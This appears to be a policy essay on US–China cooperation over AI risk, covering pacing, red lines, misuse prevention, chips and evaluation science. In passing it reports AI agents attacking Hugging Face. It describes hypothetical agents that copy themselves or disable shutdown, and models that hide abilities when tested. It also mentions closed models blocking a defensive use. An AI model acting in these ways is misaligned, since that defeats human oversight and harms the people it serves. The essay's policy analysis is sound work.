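The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that safety researchers lack time more than they lack chips, energy or money, and that the US and Chinese governments could give them more of it. The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories fear that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They want the US government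 to support international efforts to set a deliberate pace for automated AI development, but they did not say how.

It wanted American officials to begin the September 2026 talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, that July. They would then ask directly whether China was open to slowing development when a serious danger appeared. The think tank proposed five results:

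- a channel for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a statement by the two presidents

None of these would slow anything by itself. The think tank wants to settle first which dangers would justify slowing down. The phrase "genuine security threat" is a shrewd choice because it comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted the talks to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition.

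Pacing could mean delaying a model's release until it passes certain tests, pausing training once a model reaches a certain ability, or limiting how much of their AI research companies hand over to AI. These measures would impose very different burdens, and the companies have not settled which form pacing should take. Anthropic says it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist has written about coordinating to slow down as needed. Both companies paused training on new models after incidents in July, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein describes Anthropic's proposal as an unprecedented form of AI arms control that may be imperative but will be hard to achieve.

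### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and Western countries have produced a more exact list of what AI systems must not do. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023. The participants warned that uncontrolled frontier AI development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

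At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines, which they set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should copy or improve itself, or build others of similar ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
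- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

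The line on weapons mainly concerns misuse, while the others mainly concern loss of control. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

The scientists also proposed strong means of enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Companies would get access to global markets only if international auditors found that their home country's rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

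Later in 2024 the group met in Venice and, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked developers to make their case to the authorities in their own country while an international body coordinated standards. A rival could accept this more easily than foreign inspectors, at least at first, though the group expected the international body to take on verification over time. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

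The statement from their 2026 meeting in London was instead mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. This complicates the case for putting loss of control first in diplomacy, since scientists who had warned about it for years chose to press governments on misuse. They may have reasoned that governments will act sooner on a threat they already recognise, and that being able to test models for one danger will help with the other.

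### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting on AI and international security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align and monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, and for fast reporting of incidents.

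Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted governments to be able to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. He proposed common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

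ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both said they would slow down if they saw a threat, but that their companies had each released new models in the previous week. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this weakens the industry's usual claim that it is trapped in a race. If one company can slow down alone, a treaty is less obviously necessary, although a company that does so repeatedly may fall behind a less careful competitor.

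Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagreed with the other executives about the main danger. He worried more about a few companies and countries having powerful AI while everyone else went without, and he warned against science-fiction imagery and treating AI systems like people. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model.

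Some governments were receptive. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI must not advance faster than people can understand, assess and control its risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Neither the United States nor China took up the idea of slowing down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

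### What Chinese leaders and scholars say about control

President Xi Jinping has discussed loss of control more directly than Fu did. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control. He also said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advanced, in the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

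In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

Chinese policy already included this idea. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles, though the framework is guidance, not law. Two months earlier, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to *World AI Conference Recap*. Some American researchers share this concern.

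Chinese scholars generally treat loss of control as one shared risk among several. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a set of essays published through Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In it, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the technical risks both countries face, and hopes that approaching AI through such risks could recast the two competitors as "co-risk bearers". Xiao Qian says unofficial US–China dialogues cover loss of control, but she emphasises cyberattacks and biological misuse.

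Sun also thinks the two countries have more room to cooperate on civilian AI than on military AI, because nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness. CNAS, as the previous section explained, considers military AI the most tractable subject. The two views may be compatible. Presidents can agree in one sentence that humans will control nuclear launches, but officials who try to work out the details soon run into military secrets. Talks on civilian AI can run into secrets too, because companies guard the details of their most capable models.

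*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who includes loss of control in autonomous systems among the topics for talks. She says the exchange must be reciprocal and that China would not accept a compliance system designed by the United States alone. In the same newsletter, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a major foreign policy think tank, warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems. They argue that only China and the United States can lead a response.

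### Where the two governments mean the same thing by human control

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi again said that AI must always remain under human control. Officials in both capitals can agree with him in the sense that people must be able to see what a system is doing and stop it. An agent that copied itself to foreign servers and disabled its off switch would be out of control by any reasonable Chinese or American definition. In 2024 the two governments agreed on a similar principle for one decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons.

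Arcesati explains that the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, may also refer in Chinese policy to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought an essay in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to extend human control to preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment as international safety researchers understand it.

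The two meanings can lead to opposite verdicts. If a chatbot does exactly what its developers intended, including answering questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, an alignment researcher would consider it under control, but a Chinese regulator would not. A model that never discusses politics but hides its mistakes from its engineers could pass a censor's review, yet it would alarm researchers in both countries.

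The party's concern for its own power may still strengthen the case for cooperation. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten party rule. It suspects that Chinese leaders think they can manage their own companies, and that they worry more about an American company rushing out a model under commercial pressure. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to ask how American companies test their systems.

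Americans also disagree about who should exercise control. Altman told the Security Council that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape the most important decisions about AI. Hours before Xi spoke at the White House, President Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI where it was, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

A joint promise of "human control" would therefore leave open which humans the two governments mean. A narrower text could require that operators always be able to shut a system down and that no system copy itself without permission. Both governments could sign it without the United States appearing to endorse Chinese censorship or China accepting American views on free speech.

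### The objection that the danger is speculative

Hubinger puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. No record of past cases supports such a figure. Sceptics can accept that agents misbehave and still doubt that misbehaviour will grow into catastrophe. Companies may get better at containing them as they learn from each incident.

Supporters reply that governments cannot wait for a record of disasters if the first one might be irreversible. They can also point to the 2026 incidents, which Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, considers the most persuasive evidence to show China. She called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral sign so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. But the attack does not establish that an agent could resist a determined effort to stop it.

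How much this uncertainty matters depends on the remedy. Sharing incident reports has few downsides and would be worth doing even if catastrophe were very unlikely. Slowing frontier AI development could delay medical and economic benefits, so governments need better evidence before they agree to it.

Chinese officials reportedly had a similar doubt in 2024, when they regarded loss of control as a theoretical problem. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, offers an explanation. When Chinese models lagged behind American ones, she writes, decision-makers saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. The decision-makers' tone has changed now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

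Xi's recent statements show that Beijing is not ignoring the subject, but it is still unclear how seriously Beijing takes it. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would be better evidence of concern than more speeches.

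### The objection that slowing down helps the leader

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the US government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using fear as marketing. Roytburg notes that rich companies could most easily afford the extensive testing that Amodei and Altman want.

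Governments have the same suspicion about other countries. China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Xi, in the part of his Shanghai speech on human control, also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. A Chinese official who hears Trump boast of a large American lead has good reason to ask who would gain if everyone stopped.

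Whether an agreement to limit AI development would preserve one country's lead depends on its design. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If both countries stopped training new models today, that lead would last as long as the pause. If they instead agreed not to pass a certain level of ability until better tests existed, American companies would reach the limit first and have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. This limit would disadvantage the leader more, which helps explain why American officials may like it less than Chinese officials do.

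Treasury Secretary Bessent has rejected a pause for a related reason, saying on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress is slightly hopeful that Chinese cooperation might change this reasoning, but it concedes that American policy might stay the same.

CCTV's post also challenged the United States to show that any rules would apply to its own companies, and named Anthropic in particular. Washington has already restricted some American models more than Chinese ones. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of one of its models. It also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework. But the administration has kept that framework secret, so Beijing cannot easily judge how strict it is.

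## The case for preventing misuse and the spread of dangerous models

The United States and China would give up much less by keeping powerful AI models away from terrorists and criminals than by slowing down development. Each could continue to develop whatever it liked, as long as it kept the most dangerous results from third parties.

Both governments have a lot to lose if they fail to prevent misuse. An armed group that could black out a region or start an epidemic would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. It would also be harder to deter than a rival government, since it might have no territory or economy to retaliate against.

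Misuse is also less embarrassing for both governments to discuss, because the blame falls on someone else. A government that reports a military accident admits a mistake by its own forces, and one that discusses loss of control admits that its companies may not be able to manage their products.

American and Chinese police already cooperate against some crimes. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that their countries' work against narcotics and online fraud had brought results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He also asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI. But police cooperation can stop suddenly, as it did in August 2022, when China suspended joint work on drugs and transnational crime because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan.

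Another reason neither country can solve this problem alone is that attackers can turn to the other country's models. Suppose American models refuse 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon and Chinese models refuse 90 percent. Raising the American figure to 99.9 percent would barely hinder a determined attacker, because the Chinese models were already the easier option. A country can reduce its own share of the loss-of-control risk alone, but its safeguards against misuse do little if an equally capable foreign model lacks them.

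### How AI could help a non-state group

The worry is what specialists call uplift, or how much more harm someone can do with a model's help than without it. Chan distinguishes two forms in *AI risks from non-state actors*. AI can let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and it can give people abilities they previously lacked the knowledge or money to acquire.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of the first form. Skilled hackers are scarce, and searching software for weaknesses takes them a long time. A criminal group with a capable model could run hundreds of agents in parallel, each looking for weaknesses and writing programs to exploit them. Officials took this risk more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly.

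The main fear about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply expertise. It could answer questions that would otherwise require a trained scientist, help plan the work and suggest what to do when something fails. Specialised design tools raise a different concern. Researchers use them to create new proteins and other biological constructs, but someone might use them to make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. Chan considers biological weapons particularly concerning because their effects could be global.

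Knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. It had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. An AI model might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, but it could not have supplied the materials or practical skill.

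Qi Haotian, one of two Chinese contributors to the same collection, argues that the danger comes from AI combined with other conditions. An AI design tool is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. A deepfake does limited harm alone but can do much more as part of a coordinated campaign in an unstable country. On this view, governments should worry about weak policing and weak laboratory oversight as well as models.

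### Measures to prevent misuse

The first measure is to protect a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, so a company might limit which employees can copy them and watch for large transfers out of its network. Governments can help by checking companies' defences and warning them about hackers.

Companies can also reserve a model's most sensitive abilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, while letting it answer ordinary questions for everyone. Most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors or researchers, and a model that refused them all would be much less useful. The US government imposed a strict version of this approach in 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

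Tests for dangerous capabilities show which models need this treatment. Testers might give a model tasks that resemble parts of an attack, or compare how well people do such tasks with and without its help. The results are sensitive because a detailed account of what a model can do would also interest an attacker.

Sharing warnings is the measure that most needs a foreign government's cooperation. Suppose an American company notices several accounts asking related questions about a toxin, each phrased to look harmless, and closes the accounts. Their users can open new ones with a Chinese company the same day. Chan wants the two governments to share examples of such requests, the pattern of behaviour, the likely aim and, where possible, the identity of the group. The Chinese company could then search for the same pattern.

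These warnings could be awkward to share. An American company might have to pass a user's messages to Chinese police, who could use them against someone Washington considers a dissident. The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, and China objected strongly. Warnings that described methods without naming people would avoid some of this trouble but would be less useful to investigators.

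### Bessent's protocol and the Brookings–Tsinghua essays

During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent made misuse the American government's public reason for talks when he announced the protocol to keep non-state actors from obtaining models. Five days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed a less specific commitment by the two presidents to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

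Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent also thought Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. Bessent then spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and rolling them out to the world. This may have reassured American listeners, but a Chinese official could reasonably have taken the proposed protocol for a set of American rules.

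Experts from the two countries had worked through the idea in more detail before the summit, in the collection that includes Chan's essay. The collection came out of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Two American and two Chinese contributors support cooperation against misuse, but on different conditions.

Chan wants the two countries to adopt common safety guidelines for deploying models, exchange threat information and set up an emergency channel. The guidelines would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. The channel would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other. His main condition is that each government have the new technical staff and domestic political support needed to make any of this work.

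Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings endorses these proposals but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear programmes easier to monitor, and governments have never agreed on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests screening people who order synthetic DNA and using professional communities to monitor top scientists' work. He thinks such efforts will probably work only if the major powers stop directing advanced technology against one another, so he urges China and Taiwan to reach a political settlement both can accept.

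Qi sets three conditions for cooperation. It should address specific problems, such as attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small steps, beginning with each country separately adopting similar safeguards, so that a failure in one part would not ruin the rest. And it should not hold back economic development, especially in poorer countries.

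Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese contributor, argues that the United States and China must aim to restrict non-state groups, not each other's AI. Zheng opposes any broad attempt to deny countries technology. An agreement between only two countries would also be too narrow, since attackers could use models from a third. Zheng therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations.

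The Chinese government has endorsed the general aim of preventing misuse. The chair's statement from the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for joint action against the malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. Xiao considers misuse by such groups the clearest opening for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments agree on categories of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities.

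Non-state actors are harder to distinguish from state actors than these texts suggest. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of a private Chinese company with hacking for the Chinese government, among other customers. Washington would see such a company as an arm of the state, while Beijing could deny any connection. Focusing on non-state actors also leaves out attacks that either government orders, although states have some of the most capable hackers.

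### What carries over from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the obvious precedent for two rivals agreeing to keep a dangerous technology from others. American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts in August 1967, while their countries were still building up their own arsenals, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, and the United States did not want many more nuclear states, even among its allies.

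The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Zheng credits the nuclear regime with limiting terrorists as well as states, although the treaty mainly addressed states. Zheng describes three pillars that supported the regime. Governments tightly controlled nuclear materials and technology. They took responsibility for policing companies and individuals on their own territory. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

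The agreement on terrorism is the easiest part to copy. Washington and Beijing could declare now that nobody may use AI to make a biological weapon, without changing their own plans. National responsibility also carries over fairly well, since both governments can order their companies to test models and protect their weights. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which both countries voted for in 2004, may be a closer precedent for this than the treaty. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, but lets each state write its own.

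The analogy with nuclear weapons fails on control of materials. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh it, seal it and notice if some is missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there can't tell whether copies exist. Any number of groups could also use copies of one stolen file, whereas each bomb needs its own plutonium.

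Governments ran most early nuclear programmes, but private companies build AI models and sell access to them. Zheng notes that frontier systems are already available at very low cost and concludes that governments cannot rely on limiting quantities or materials.

Nonproliferation could still give defenders more time. If companies with closed models keep a dangerous ability to themselves for six months, banks and hospitals can use that time to repair their software before criminals have the same tools. Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses that Mythos had exposed. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because a country can't protect its population from an unknown pathogen as easily as it can patch software.

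A short delay also helps only those who can use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could harden their systems, and by July the programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none of them were Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. An American company has good reasons not to give a rival country a powerful hacking tool, but Chinese banks and power companies had the same weaknesses and did not get this help.

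China initially denounced the treaty as an attempt by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly, and joined only in 1992. Many developing countries still complain that the nuclear powers have held others to their commitments more faithfully than they have kept their own. An AI agreement that left the United States and China with the best models and required other countries to do without them would invite the same complaint.

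### Open-weight models and Moonshot's restraint

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which are the hardest kind to keep from anyone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't close a suspicious account or recall the file. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its refusals may be weak to begin with. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a risk evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

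If Washington made preventing misuse its top priority, it would probably ask China to stop publishing its most capable models. Chinese companies would regard this as an attack on their business, because they give models away so that developers at home and abroad will build on them. The request would also be hypocritical, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value", and MacCarthy and Schonander noted a year later that the United States placed no restrictions on American ones.

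Open weights also have defensive uses, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A small hospital or a poor country's government may depend on a model it can run without a foreign company's permission.

Before publishing a model, a developer can reduce the danger by leaving certain material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

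Moonshot restrained itself unilaterally, accepting a product that was weaker on one measure though no agreement required it to. This safeguard may also be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model.

But the previous model had scored 33 percent. The score rose by 48 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain and still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. The company also had a reason to look responsible, because American officials had been discussing sanctions on Chinese AI companies since the summer. The case shows that a Chinese developer will give up a modest amount of capability to limit misuse, but not that it would withhold a model altogether.

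### Distillation and chips

Washington also complains that Chinese developers copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. According to Asia Times (2026), Bessent said on 21 July 2026 that the administration was finding evidence of it, and he also raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and AI hegemonism.

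In September, three American security agencies made the accusation more formal by naming six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters explained in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

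Distillation makes it harder to separate misuse from competition. To an American official, it can pass dangerous abilities from a guarded model to one that anybody can download. The remedy is to check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns of questions, the same methods a company would use to find terrorists. A Chinese developer could therefore suspect that a user-screening agreement was really meant to keep Chinese companies out.

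Chips cause a sharper dispute. They are the closest thing in AI to plutonium because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. The United States has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from China since 2019 and Nvidia's best AI chips since October 2022. In November 2026, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

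A terrorist group does not need the restricted chips, because it is unlikely to train a frontier model and far more likely to use someone else's. Chip controls restrict a rival state and its companies. One can still defend them as nonproliferation, on the grounds that fewer developers of powerful models means fewer places a model could leak from. But under that approach China is one of the parties to keep out, rather than a partner as it would be in an agreement on terrorists.

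Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The Commerce Department nonetheless issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

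According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and has led the AI talks with China, so officials in Beijing could hardly treat the restrictions as the work of a separate, more hostile part of the American government.

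Some Chinese commentators had expected this. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the talks would produce only toothless clauses on risk and that Washington would show its policy of containment more openly after the November elections. The rule came two weeks after the elections, but it also followed a scandal over suspected chip smuggling, over which Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job. The elections may therefore have had little to do with it.

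### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered other countries a different bargain that combines access to AI with safety. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. No major Western democracy joined. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology and services among WAICO's objectives, along with safe and ethical AI.

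More countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Togo, Sudan and Iran (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Beijing sees a wide membership as evidence that poorer countries want a share of the technology. An American official who considers Iran a sponsor of terrorism might instead see a body that promised Iran better AI as part of the proliferation problem.

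Xiao writes that some people in Washington consider WAICO a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. The new chip rule will probably strengthen the sense that there are two camps, because Indonesia belongs to WAICO and now faces extra licensing. Pakistan, another founder, had warned the Security Council in September against using safety to deny countries technology.

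WAICO could eventually help prevent misuse. Zheng wants any agreement to extend beyond the two largest AI powers, and WAICO could ask its members to adopt safeguards in return for useful technology, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty combined restrictions with access to peaceful nuclear technology. So far, its published aims are general and would not stop a member from passing a dangerous model to an armed group.

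### Whether a narrow deal can survive these disputes

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments can work together on misuse if they leave out their larger disputes over chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Under their proposal, technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons, and how they reduce those risks. The two sides would not trade concessions, so a dispute over chips would not leave either side waiting for one it was owed.

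People can support this approach without liking China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants much tighter chip controls but doesn't think they would rule out cooperation on AI safety. He also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, though he is more ambitious than MacCarthy and Schonander in hoping for agreements that would constrain both countries' AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports other former American officials' view that safety talks would benefit the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and may respond by sending people who know less.

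The events of November give the idea some support. The new chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments can evidently talk about AI risk while they argue over the technology, but a general statement about military decisions is easy to agree on.

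Although Bessent hoped to work with China, his remarks after the summit were less encouraging for cooperation on misuse specifically. He called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them and described the American lead as the best defence. Six months earlier, he had presented non-state groups as the shared problem.

Keeping open-source policy off the agenda would also defeat much of the purpose of a misuse agreement, because terrorists could still download a capable Chinese model. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that nobody yet knows how to keep safeguards working in a model that users can alter, and that the two countries could work on this problem without asking China to stop publishing its models.

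A narrow deal is probably more realistic for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Both governments have joined the convention that bans biological weapons, and neither could be sure that an epidemic would spare its own people. But both spy on each other's computer networks and prepare to attack them, so their intelligence agencies might want to keep for their own use a newly discovered software weakness that would also help a criminal.

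## The case for a shared science of AI safety

The United States and China cannot keep dangerous models from terrorists, or agree to stop short of a dangerous level of ability, unless they can tell which models are dangerous. Neither government has a test that the other accepts. Supporters of a shared science would therefore start by having researchers in the two countries work, together or in parallel, on measuring what AI systems can do and on keeping them safe. They expect other agreements to become easier once both sides trust the measurements.

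The research would build on existing collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

Companies in the United States and China also develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts. In 2025 the two countries had 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. A science of AI safety that left out either country would miss many of the systems it is meant to explain.

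Supporters add that some safety knowledge helps everyone without strengthening a rival. If a Chinese company learned a better way to stop an agent from copying itself, Americans would be safer too, and the agent would be no better at hacking American networks.

### One model, two measurements

If a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries, a laboratory that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success would report about 65 percent. Both figures would be accurate, but if the two governments had agreed to withhold any model that scored above 50 percent, only the government using the second test would think the agreement applied.

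The UN panel notes that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. A model may also have memorised a test's answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Regulators in different countries have no comparable standards for evaluation, so American and Chinese officials who disagree about a model have no common figures to refer to.

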